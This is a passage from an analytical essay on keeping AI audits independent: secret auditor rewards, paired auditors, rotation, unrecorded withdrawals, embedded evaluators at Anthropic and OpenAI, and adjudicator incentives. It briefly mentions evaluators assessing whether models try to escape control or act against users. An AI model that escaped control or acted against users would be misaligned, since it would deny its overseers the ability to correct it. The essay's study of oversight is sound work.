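| 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The developer's best bribe is 50, and the auditor refuses it half the time. If the developer knew that the auditor's reward was 50, it would offer 51, she would always accept, and it would keep 49. The average reward is the same in both schemes, but keeping the auditor's reward secret halves the developer's gain from bribery and means that she reports half of the faults.

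Secrecy also makes it cheaper to deter corner-cutting. Suppose cutting corners saves the developer 50 and a report costs it 100. If the developer knows the auditor's reward for reporting, a reward of 50 is enough, because buying the auditor's silence would use up the whole saving. Secretly giving half of the auditors a reward of 50 and the other half nothing works just as well. If the developer offers a tiny bribe, half of the auditors refuse it and report, so the developer loses 50 on average, which cancels its saving. If it offers 50, the bribe itself cancels the saving. The average reward falls from 50 to 25. With the best possible spread of rewards, the average is about 15, according to Ortner and Chassang's formula.

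Auditors may resent random pay, so one suggested alternative is to vary scrutiny. Every auditor could receive the same fee and lose it if a second examination shows that she hid a fault. The regulator would tell each auditor privately how likely that examination was. An honest auditor would earn the same however likely it was, and any auditor would struggle to prove to the developer that she was under little scrutiny. The developer couldn't rely on an auditor's claim to be under a lot of scrutiny either, since those under little would say the same to get a larger bribe.

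Undercover inspectors have a similar effect. In an operation called Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who couldn't tell the officers from ordinary inspectors had to risk arrest or offer a bribe large enough to tempt even a police officer.

Random rewards can make bribery more profitable when auditors already differ in ways the developer can't see. Suppose each auditor has a private price for lying, because of her conscience, and the chance that it is below x is (x/100)², so high prices are common and low ones rare. A known reward of 20 then leaves the developer an expected gain of 7.6 from bribery. If the regulator secretly pays half of the auditors 40 and the rest nothing, the gain rises to 8.7, because the auditors paid 40 were already hard to corrupt and those paid nothing have become much easier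 to corrupt. Ortner and Chassang give a rule of thumb: some randomness helps if the developer's best bribe under a known reward is no more than half of what a report would cost it.

A regulator won't know the size of the bribes, but she can compare reports from auditors with different rewards. Suppose most auditors have a reward of 50 and a few have 0 or 100. If the auditors on 0 report a fault in 2% of audits, those on 50 in 5% and those on 100 in 12%, the two extremes average 7%, which is more than 5%. Moving more auditors from the middle to the extremes should therefore reduce corner-cutting. She can't just compare total reports before and after a change, because fewer reports might mean either fewer faults or more bribery. The comparison needs many auditors working at the same time, because with a handful of AI evaluators and a few audits a year, random variation would hide the differences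 between groups.

### A card game against bribery

Stapenhurst and Clausen give the developer secret information too. In *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (2026), a regulator hires an auditor to find out whether a hotel would harm wildlife. The hotel is worth £10 million to its developer, so a known reward of £10.1 million would stop the auditor from selling her silence. Stapenhurst and Clausen halve that cost with a game similar to poker.

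The regulator secretly gives the auditor and the developer each a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor produces her evidence, both reveal their numbers, and either one wins £10.1 million if their number is at least twice the other's. Each wins a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays £5.05 million on average.

Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. Someone with a number close to 1 has almost an even chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth about £5.05 million, so they refuse the £5 million. Each side then knows that a partner who is still willing to deal has a lower number, so people with the next-highest numbers also do better by refusing. This continues until nobody accepts. Buyers of used cars face a similar problem because the owners most eager to sell tend to have the worst cars.

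A criminal organisation could defeat the simple game by collecting both numbers and telling the players when to make a deal. Stapenhurst and Clausen therefore replace the fixed half with a third random number. They prove that no scheme that blocks every such arrangement can be noticeably cheaper, and that the cost is inversely proportional to the number of monitors.

Few politicians would agree to a lottery that can pay a developer £10.1 million after an auditor catches the developer. Stapenhurst and Clausen reduce this problem by choosing numbers that favour the auditor. The last result seems more useful for AI, because it is harder to bribe several staff and auditors who could each reveal a fault than to bribe one person.

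### Sending a second auditor

A second auditor could expose the first, but the developer might bribe her as well, and a third auditor could be bribed too. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) stop this regress by having the regulator send two auditors at once and keep them apart. If their reports differ, the regulator rewards the one with evidence of a fault and punishes the other.

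Suppose hiding the fault is worth 100 to the developer, so it can pay each auditor at most 50. The regulator sets both the reward and the punishment at 60.

| | Second auditor reports the fault | Second auditor hides it |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor reports the fault | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| First auditor hides it | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each auditor does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both tell the truth and the regulator never has to pay the reward. The scheme costs her only the second auditor's fee. In the standing example, that is about $80,000 for testing, instead of a $10 million reward for each fault.

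Kofman and Lawarrée assume that auditors never make mistakes. Two honest auditors who each find 80% of faults will disagree about 32% of faulty systems, and the one who missed the fault will look as if she took a bribe. They will also disagree about almost 10% of sound systems because one of them flags a fault that isn't there. The regulator would need to read their working papers before rewarding or punishing either.

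It also matters that the auditors can't identify or contact each other. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest that a principal can keep auditors from communicating by drawing them from a very large pool, and warn that collusion becomes more likely if the same people deal with each other repeatedly. In AI auditing, the pool is small and the same auditors meet repeatedly. If only three organisations can do a given audit, each auditor can guess who the other is, and they will meet again next year.

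Sending the second auditor only some of the time saves money, but it can allow collusion. Kofman and Lawarrée find that, under what they consider reasonable limits on rewards and punishments, the regulator can't stop collusion if the auditors always know who is first and who is second, or if they never know. The regulator can stop it by sometimes telling the second auditor that she is second. An auditor who knows this can collect the reward for exposing the first, so she demands a larger bribe. The developer has already paid the first auditor and doesn't know whether the second has been told, so a bribe that large is no longer profitable.

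It is simpler to use a checker whom nobody can bribe, if one exists. In their 1993 paper, Kofman and Lawarrée contrasted cheap internal auditors who might collude with costly external ones who would not. A government institute with salaried staff might come close to the external kind. Suppose it repeats some audits at random and finds 80% of the faults that the first auditor hid. If it exposes a hidden fault with probability x, a deal fails when

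x ≥ value of hiding the fault / (value of hiding the fault + penalties for hiding it).

If the fault is worth $10 million and the penalties total $10 million, x has to reach 50%, so the institute must repeat 62.5% of audits. With penalties of $90 million, it needs to repeat only 12.5%.

The penalties in this formula can fall on the auditor or the developer. An auditor with $300,000 in the bank can't pay a $90 million penalty, but a leading developer can. Fining the developer for the fault itself makes the auditor's silence worth more to it, as Kofman and Lawarrée showed, while fining it for concealing the fault makes buying that silence riskier. The developer should therefore pay much more for a fault it paid someone to hide than for one its auditor reported. This works best against explicit bribes, because a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that a job offer was a reward for silence.

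### Rotation and the loss of expertise

An unwritten deal between an auditor and a developer depends on both expecting more audits together. An auditor who does the developer a favour this year can't sue if it fails to return the favour next year, so she has to believe that it will want her help again. If both know which audit will be her last, then in theory she has no reason to do a favour in that audit, the developer has no reason to reward her for the year before, and the same reasoning rules out favours in every earlier year. In practice, a developer may still repay old favours so that its next auditor hears about it.

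A new auditor also starts with less knowledge. Suppose she finds 60% of faults in her first year and 80% in each later year, but from the sixth year she has grown close to the developer and hides a quarter of what she finds. She reports 70% of faults on average if the regulator replaces her every two years, 76% if every five years, and 68% if every ten. Very frequent rotation can therefore leave nearly as many faults unreported as very long tenure.

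Financial auditing offers some evidence on both effects. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared American companies by how long they had kept the same audit firm. They found that financial reports were of lower quality in the second and third years than in the fourth to eighth, and found no decline after nine years or more. But these companies chose when to change auditors, and a company in trouble may be more likely to change, so the study can't show what compulsory rotation would do.

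Chinese law limits how long an individual partner may sign a company's audits. Lennox, Wu and Zhang found in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) that auditors there required more corrections to company accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. As under South Korea's rule, the prospect of a successor probably made the departing partner more careful.

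For AI, changing the people who lead an audit therefore looks safer than changing the whole organisation. The new leader inherits the files and test software, and can work beside the old one for a few weeks. But the organisation still wants the developer's business, even if its staff rotate. Rotating organisations would help more if there were enough of them. If three take turns, one year each, the first is back in the fourth year, and the developer can return its favour then. Even in Gujarat, which has many audit firms, a three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reports.

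Rotation can build expertise. Ortner and Chassang note that Ohio's environmental agency rotated its staff in 2014 partly to give inspectors more experience and make their standards more uniform. An auditor who has examined three developers' models may recognise a fault that someone who has seen only one developer's models would miss.

### Jobs and other business

Raji and colleagues say that an audited company can compromise its auditor by, among other things, selecting, paying or employing them. Some of the clearest evidence about employment comes from credit ratings. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings analysts gave companies they later joined with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, but not those of other companies.

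A cooling-off period makes a future job less valuable as a reward. If only one job offer in three would still stand after a two-year wait, the AI auditor's expected gain from silence falls from $300,000 to $100,000. But the wait also burdens honest auditors, and could keep some of the people auditing needs most out of the field. A researcher who could earn far more at a developer may refuse to become an auditor if that means waiting two years before taking such a job, or may demand higher pay to make up for the wait.

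The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002, has a narrower rule that bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. This puts the burden on the audit firm and the company instead of ending the individual's career. An AI regime could similarly require an auditor to report any job talks with a developer at once and stop auditing that developer, while leaving her free to audit others. Someone else should then re-examine her recent clean reports on that developer, because she may have been hoping for the job long before the talks began.

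The same act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. For AI, a ban on other business would stop developers from using it to pay auditors cheaply, as described earlier, but it would also exclude large firms that already sell services to developers and have the staff and money that small evaluators lack. A regulator with few candidates could let such a firm conduct audits, but only of developers that are not its clients. The regulator would then have to watch for swaps, in which one firm is lenient towards a second firm's client and expects the same in return.

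## Setting the terms of access and publication

A ban on other business removes most of the financial ties between auditor and developer, but even an auditor who accepts nothing from the developer depends on it for access. Suppose donors give a non-profit $2 million a year because it can examine a leading developer's unreleased models. If an adverse report lowers the chance that the developer invites the non-profit back by ten percentage points, the non-profit loses $200,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for the paid auditor in the renewal example.

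The developer also decides what an auditor may examine and often has a say in what she publishes. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers needed its approval to publish and that it had the final say on what its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, included from their work. By the end of 2026 some evaluators had won much better terms.

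### Choosing what the auditor sees

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being faulty, and its developer opens only half of it to a careful auditor. If the developer doesn't know where any fault lies, she finds 40% of faults instead of 80%, and the chance that a system with a clean report is faulty rises from 2.3% to 6.6%. If the developer does know, it can show her the half without the fault. She then flags faulty systems no more often than sound ones, so a clean report leaves the chance of a fault at 10%. An auditor who can see only half of the system should therefore choose the half herself or pick it at random.

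A limit on time can have the same effect. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to an October 2026 Reuters report on talks between developers and evaluators, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have had to reach their conclusions without those transcripts.

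The timing of an auditor's access also matters. The evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An auditor who receives only the finished model can't check those procedures.

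### Withdrawing without a trace

A developer that can't change a report may still be able to withdraw from the audit before publication. Suppose 2,000 developers have one system each, and half, chosen at random, join a voluntary audit. They may withdraw at any time, and nobody will reveal that they took part. Every developer whose system is flagged withdraws.

Of the 1,000 developers that join, 125 receive a flag, and 80 of those flags are right. These 125 developers disappear among the 1,000 that never joined, 100 of which have faulty systems. The public therefore sees 1,125 developers without a report, and the chance that one of them has a faulty system is

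(100 + 80) / (1,000 + 125) = 180 / 1,125 = 16%.

If the auditor had recorded the withdrawals, readers would have put the chance at 64% for the 125 that withdrew and 10% for the 1,000 that stayed out. Leaving withdrawals unrecorded makes the 125 look much safer than they are and the 1,000 look more dangerous.

How well it hides a flag depends on how many developers take part:

| Share of developers that join | Chance of a fault when there is no report |
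|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 100% | 64% |

If everyone joins, a missing report can only mean a flag, so participants can't hide a flag by leaving silently. But readers have to know that everyone joined, and the secrecy that lets participants leave silently also hides who joined.

The public register of started audits that would limit auditor shopping would solve this problem too. The auditor should make the entry, because a developer that might later want to withdraw has a reason not to. The entry should also record when a developer leaves. Suppose that 5% of participants leave before anyone has results, for unrelated reasons such as a shortage of staff. If the register doesn't separate them from the developers that left after a flag, a recorded withdrawal means a 48% chance of a fault instead of 64%, and the early leavers' systems look more likely to be faulty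 than they are.

The register should list the planned tests too. Otherwise a developer could stay in the audit to the end but remove an awkward test halfway through, and the report would look complete. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, uses this kind of pre-registration so that readers can see whether the analysis led anyone to revise the goals. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes that each report disclose who carried out the audit, its scope and methods, what access and resources the auditor had, how she protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. These disclosures help people read a finished report, but people still need a register to find out about reports that were never published.

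A register could also discourage developers from joining. In the example with half of developers taking part, a developer that doesn't know whether its system is faulty gains from a silent audit. If the result is clean, readers put the system's risk at 2.3%. If the system is flagged, the developer withdraws and readers put the risk at 16%. The average is 4%, compared with 16% if the developer stays out. With a register, readers put a flagged system's risk at 64%, and the average rises to 10%, the same as for a developer that stays out. The audit then offers no advantage on average, and the developer still has to use staff time and share secrets.

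Developers that know their systems better would respond differently. If it joins the register, a developer that knows its system is sound can expect readers to put its risk at about 5% on average, while one that knows its system is faulty can expect 52%. Developers with sound systems therefore have a reason to join and those with faulty systems have a reason to stay away, so readers should gradually become more suspicious of developers that don't join. This could take years because there are only a handful of leading developers, and a legal duty to take part would be quicker.

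### METR's pilot with four companies

METR offered silent exit in practice. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what confidential information it could disclose, it wrote a public report on all four.

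METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. No company had a right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. The report covers four participants, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew.

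The companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

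METR stands by its conclusions but said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. That need was one reason METR offered silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

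Careful authors drop weak claims that don't matter much, but an auditor who drops them only when they are unflattering will make every company look slightly better than her evidence does. If she has five flattering and five unflattering weak claims about a company, each 60% likely to be true, and keeps only the flattering ones, readers learn about three true strengths and none of the three true weaknesses, on average. METR did not report doing this, but a reader of such a report can't rule it out. An auditor can avoid the problem by deciding before she starts how strong a claim must be to include, flattering or not.

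The restraint on comparisons also keeps customers and regulators from learning which developer is most careful, and it denies developers credit for being more careful than their rivals. METR probably had little choice in a voluntary pilot, because the company likely to come last could have left. METR called for clearer standards on what must be disclosed to the assessor and to the public in future assessments.

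### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

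Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters, it is developing three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
3. Those in the third have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the second tier.

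SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the first tier, and METR is in the third. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators. The table compares two arrangements at each company. The details for Anthropic come from Reuters, and those for OpenAI come mainly from the evaluators' announcements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may examine | Limits on publication |
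|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto over findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Evidence on four claims about whether models try to escape control | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
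| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Selected tests of alignment, with access to a handful of models | Redactions, and no results on models used only internally |

The other two OpenAI agreements cover less of what an auditor might want to know. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and the access the two have agreed on. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that this was narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on both sides agreeing on its scope. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes many of the terms on his blog, thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

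The right to approve a report gives a developer much the same power as silent exit. If Anthropic blocked every adverse first-tier report, readers would see only the favorable ones, and they could learn little from a missing report unless they knew that the audit had started. Anthropic explained that it keeps this right for new firms while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. A newcomer may misunderstand what it sees or publish something dangerous by accident. But Anthropic also decides who moves up a tier. It has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to make that review agreeable. If strict evaluators tend to stay in the first tier, the third tier will contain firms whose earlier work Anthropic liked, and their greater freedom will give readers less assurance. Anthropic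 could reduce suspicion of favoritism by publishing the criteria for promotion in advance and letting someone else decide who has met them.

METR has published a worrying finding about Anthropic even though it had access like an employee's. Its assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to develop new models faster, released in November, alarmed some people in the field. This is encouraging, although a company preparing to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its work is getting faster. A report that Anthropic had ignored its own safety rules would be a harder test of whether METR can publish freely.

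### What evaluators may reveal about the limits

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for their embedded assessment pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will state what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

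Such a list can be useful even if OpenAI grants nothing extra. Suppose that 10% of developers have a known fault and always refuse access to the part of their system that would reveal it, while 20% of developers with sound systems refuse the same request to protect trade secrets. Of 1,000 developers, 100 refuse because of a fault and 180 to protect trade secrets, so a refusal raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 36%. Developers with good reasons for refusing will resent this, but they can clear themselves by letting a trusted third party inspect that part of the system instead.

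The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to make up for. Developers use these models before outsiders know much about them, and the Hugging Face attack began with models under test. Transluce could find a serious fault in one and be unable to tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the power to delay a release, will receive the complete findings, but customers and regulators will have to trust the committee to act on them.

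Apollo has similar rights to explain the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Outsiders can hardly check that promise, because an unfavourable document will often also contain a trade secret, which OpenAI could give as its reason for withholding it.

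Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access has already proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If Apollo finds nothing, readers will know to give that result less weight.

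### Talking to employees

An employee can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

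This makes it much more likely that the company will identify an employee who has a suspicion. The employee in the earlier example would lose $300,000 through retaliation and valued a repair at $100,000, so she stays silent when she thinks the chance of retaliation is above a third, even if she is certain that Apollo would get the fault repaired. Since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, some of its staff may well put the chance that high.

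The confirmation rule can expose her too. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a statement, OpenAI learns that somebody made it. If only three people knew the fact, OpenAI has three suspects. Apollo can first look for the fact in OpenAI's records, and if it has to ask, it can mix the request with questions it already knows the answers to. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers will then know that something is missing, but not whether OpenAI refused because the statement was secret, embarrassing or false.

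Interviewing many employees privately would protect informants better. If an auditor chooses 40 employees herself and speaks to each alone, a manager who later sees an adverse finding has 40 possible sources to consider. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams. If those observers also attended the interviews, there would be little point in holding the interviews.

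### Protecting trade secrets

Developers have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator who works at two companies could accidentally carry a training method from one to the other, and a report that explains exactly how a safeguard fails could help criminals. But readers need some of the same information that rivals want in order to judge a model's risks. If a redaction removes the evidence for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion in, readers have to trust the evaluator.

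As a precaution, the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, an evaluator working at one developer could not work for its rivals, and would depend more on that developer's goodwill. If it applied only to individuals, a large evaluator could send a separate team to each developer, but a small one would struggle to find another six people with the right skills.

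Someone who is not trying to protect the company or publish a striking report should settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of management but belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outside lawyer or retired judge with access to both the redacted and unredacted reports might be more convincing. A time limit on redactions would also help. Details of a training method may be very valuable to a rival this year but worth little in two years, when researchers could still learn from the redacted evidence.

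Evaluators also hold back to protect the practice of outside investigation. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report. Such caution may be wise while developers are free to refuse. But it also lets a developer influence a report without requesting any changes, because the evaluators know that a harsh report could lead the next company to refuse outside investigators.

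### Altman's pledge and the critics

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

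Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator. Different terms make the evaluators' findings hard to compare. OpenAI could also give the most cooperative evaluator the best access next time, although nothing suggests that it has done so.

Former staff base their criticism on closer knowledge. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and asking why access was still unsettled after Altman's public promise. All three argue, as quoted in thezvi, that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They are in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of what they say.

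Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz still welcomes the assessments as useful work by credible organisations, as long as they lead to something broader.

OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It calls the access deep and says evaluators get some of its most sensitive tools and models. It also plans a follow-up of about eight weeks with Transluce in early 2027, with broader access. This is compatible with the critics' main point. The November agreements give evaluators more than they had before but less than Altman promised, and the company can decide after each pilot whether to offer more.

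### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its terms on 18 September, two months before OpenAI signed. More than 200 people had signed its open letter by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
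- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should use organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and have unfiltered contact with the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security or privacy.
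- **Protection from retaliation.** This includes protection from lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to speak to staff alone.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the condition on access, though Anthropic withholds model architecture. The OpenAI agreements meet the second condition best, because OpenAI chose four organisations with different skills. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models and its control over interviews conflict with the third and fifth conditions.

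The Forum's members would get much of the work that the letter calls for, so they have an interest in persuading companies to embed evaluators. That is a reason to look closely at the conditions they set for themselves in the Forum's separate standard, AEF-1. It is not a reason to reject the letter's conditions, most of which make things harder for the company and easier for the reader.

After Joe Bak-Coleman published his first essay on the Forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1 as their answer. He replied in December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which describes five gaps he found in the 19-page document.

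Bak-Coleman's first complaint is that AEF-1's question about employment covers only evaluators who work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can answer no. Bak-Coleman says METR's November assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. Scientific journals ask about a longer period, which at PNAS is 48 months. OpenAI's protocols for its four evaluators do include a section on conflicts and cooling-off periods.

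The second gap, in Bak-Coleman's reading, is that AEF-1 forbids the developer under examination to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. The evaluator must, however, disclose any shares a competitor holds in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns those shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue its work there. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's investment would tend to encourage harsh findings, so a reader who looked only for leniency would miss the problem.

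He also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about the interests of family, friends and colleagues, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Longer disclosure forms could fix both problems, as well as the gap about jobs, with little effort. But a small field will always have many such ties, and a rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at a developer might leave nobody to do the work. On the panels that write medical recommendations for the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how the company's systems work, while colleagues without such ties decide what the report concludes.

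An evaluator may still soften this year's report to get access next year. A disclosure form can warn readers about that pressure but can't remove it. METR has openly described the pressure, and its Frontier Risk Report was among the early uses of AEF-1 that the Forum listed. Adopting the standard therefore didn't rule out silent exit either.

A long contract would help a little. If the developer had to give three years' notice before ending an evaluator's access, the non-profit that stood to lose $200,000 would lose it three years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that loss is still equivalent to about $150,000 today. To remove the loss, someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or the managers of a common fund, must decide which evaluators return, and the developer must be obliged to give them access.

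## Choosing who rules on a suspicion and how they are rewarded

An evaluator with secure access can find a serious fault and still have no effect if the person who rules on the finding has more to lose by upholding it than by dismissing it.

### How sure an adjudicator has to be

An adjudicator can accuse a developer wrongly or miss a real fault. Call his loss from a false accusation A, his loss from a missed fault M, and the chance that the system is faulty p. Upholding the suspicion costs him (1 − p) × A on average, and dismissing it costs him p × M, so he does better to uphold it when

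p > A / (A + M).

If upholding a false accusation and dismissing a true one harm the judge equally, he upholds any flag that is more than 50% likely to be right, including the careful auditor's, which is right 64% of the time. If upholding a false accusation harms him four times as much, he needs 80% certainty and dismisses the same flag. Out of 1,000 systems, he then dismisses all 125 flags, 80 of which are right, so the audit has no effect.

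An adjudicator can end up there without being biased. A developer will dispute every false accusation, but many missed faults never come to light. If both errors are equally embarrassing once known, and only one missed fault in four becomes known, a false accusation embarrasses him four times as much on average. The public may have the opposite priorities. If a missed fault does four times as much harm as a false accusation, the adjudicator should uphold any suspicion that is more than 20% likely to be true.

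A second auditor can help. If her errors are independent of the first auditor's and both flag the system, the chance of a fault is

(0.10 × 0.8²) / (0.10 × 0.8² + 0.90 × 0.05²) = 0.064 / 0.06625 = 97%.

| Auditors per system | Adjudicator | Flags he requires | Faults upheld (of 100) | Sound systems accused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs errors equally | 1 | 80 | 45 |
| 1 | Needs 80% certainty | More than he can get | 0 | 0 |
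| 2 | Either | 2 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | Either | 2 | 90 | 7 |

With two or three auditors, both adjudicators reach the same verdicts, so better evidence can make up for a badly placed judge. But if the auditors run the same tests and make the same mistakes, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 64%.

An adjudicator who requires two flags needs a second audit only when the first produces a flag. Ordering second audits only in those cases takes 125 extra audits instead of 1,000, which saves $87.5 million at $100,000 per audit, and the adjudicator still upholds the same 64 faults. The adjudicator should therefore have the power and the budget to order another audit before ruling.

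Dismissals also weaken deterrence. In the inspection game with imperfect tests, the auditor had to commit to visiting 27% of developers when every flag led to a penalty. If the adjudicator upholds only half of the flags, chosen at random, the auditor has to commit to visiting 53%.

### Adjudicators whom the parties choose

American brokers require their customers to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. FINRA, the industry's regulator, draws up a random list of possible arbitrators. The customer and the firm each strike some names and rank the rest. Arbitrators earn a fee only for the cases they hear. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied 4,699 of these disputes.

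An arbitrator who was one standard deviation more industry-friendly than another awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less in a median-sized case. In the 536 cases where the researchers could see the random lists from which arbitrators were chosen, those who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones.

A lenient reputation is an advantage only if one side knows the arbitrators better than the other. Brokerage firms go to arbitration repeatedly and reportedly keep private lists of whom to strike, while a customer may go only once in her life. Customers with lawyers who specialised in these cases got arbitrators whose usual awards were 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators who heard cases for customers without a lawyer. After FINRA limited the number of strikes in 2007, the firms' advantage shrank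 by more than half.

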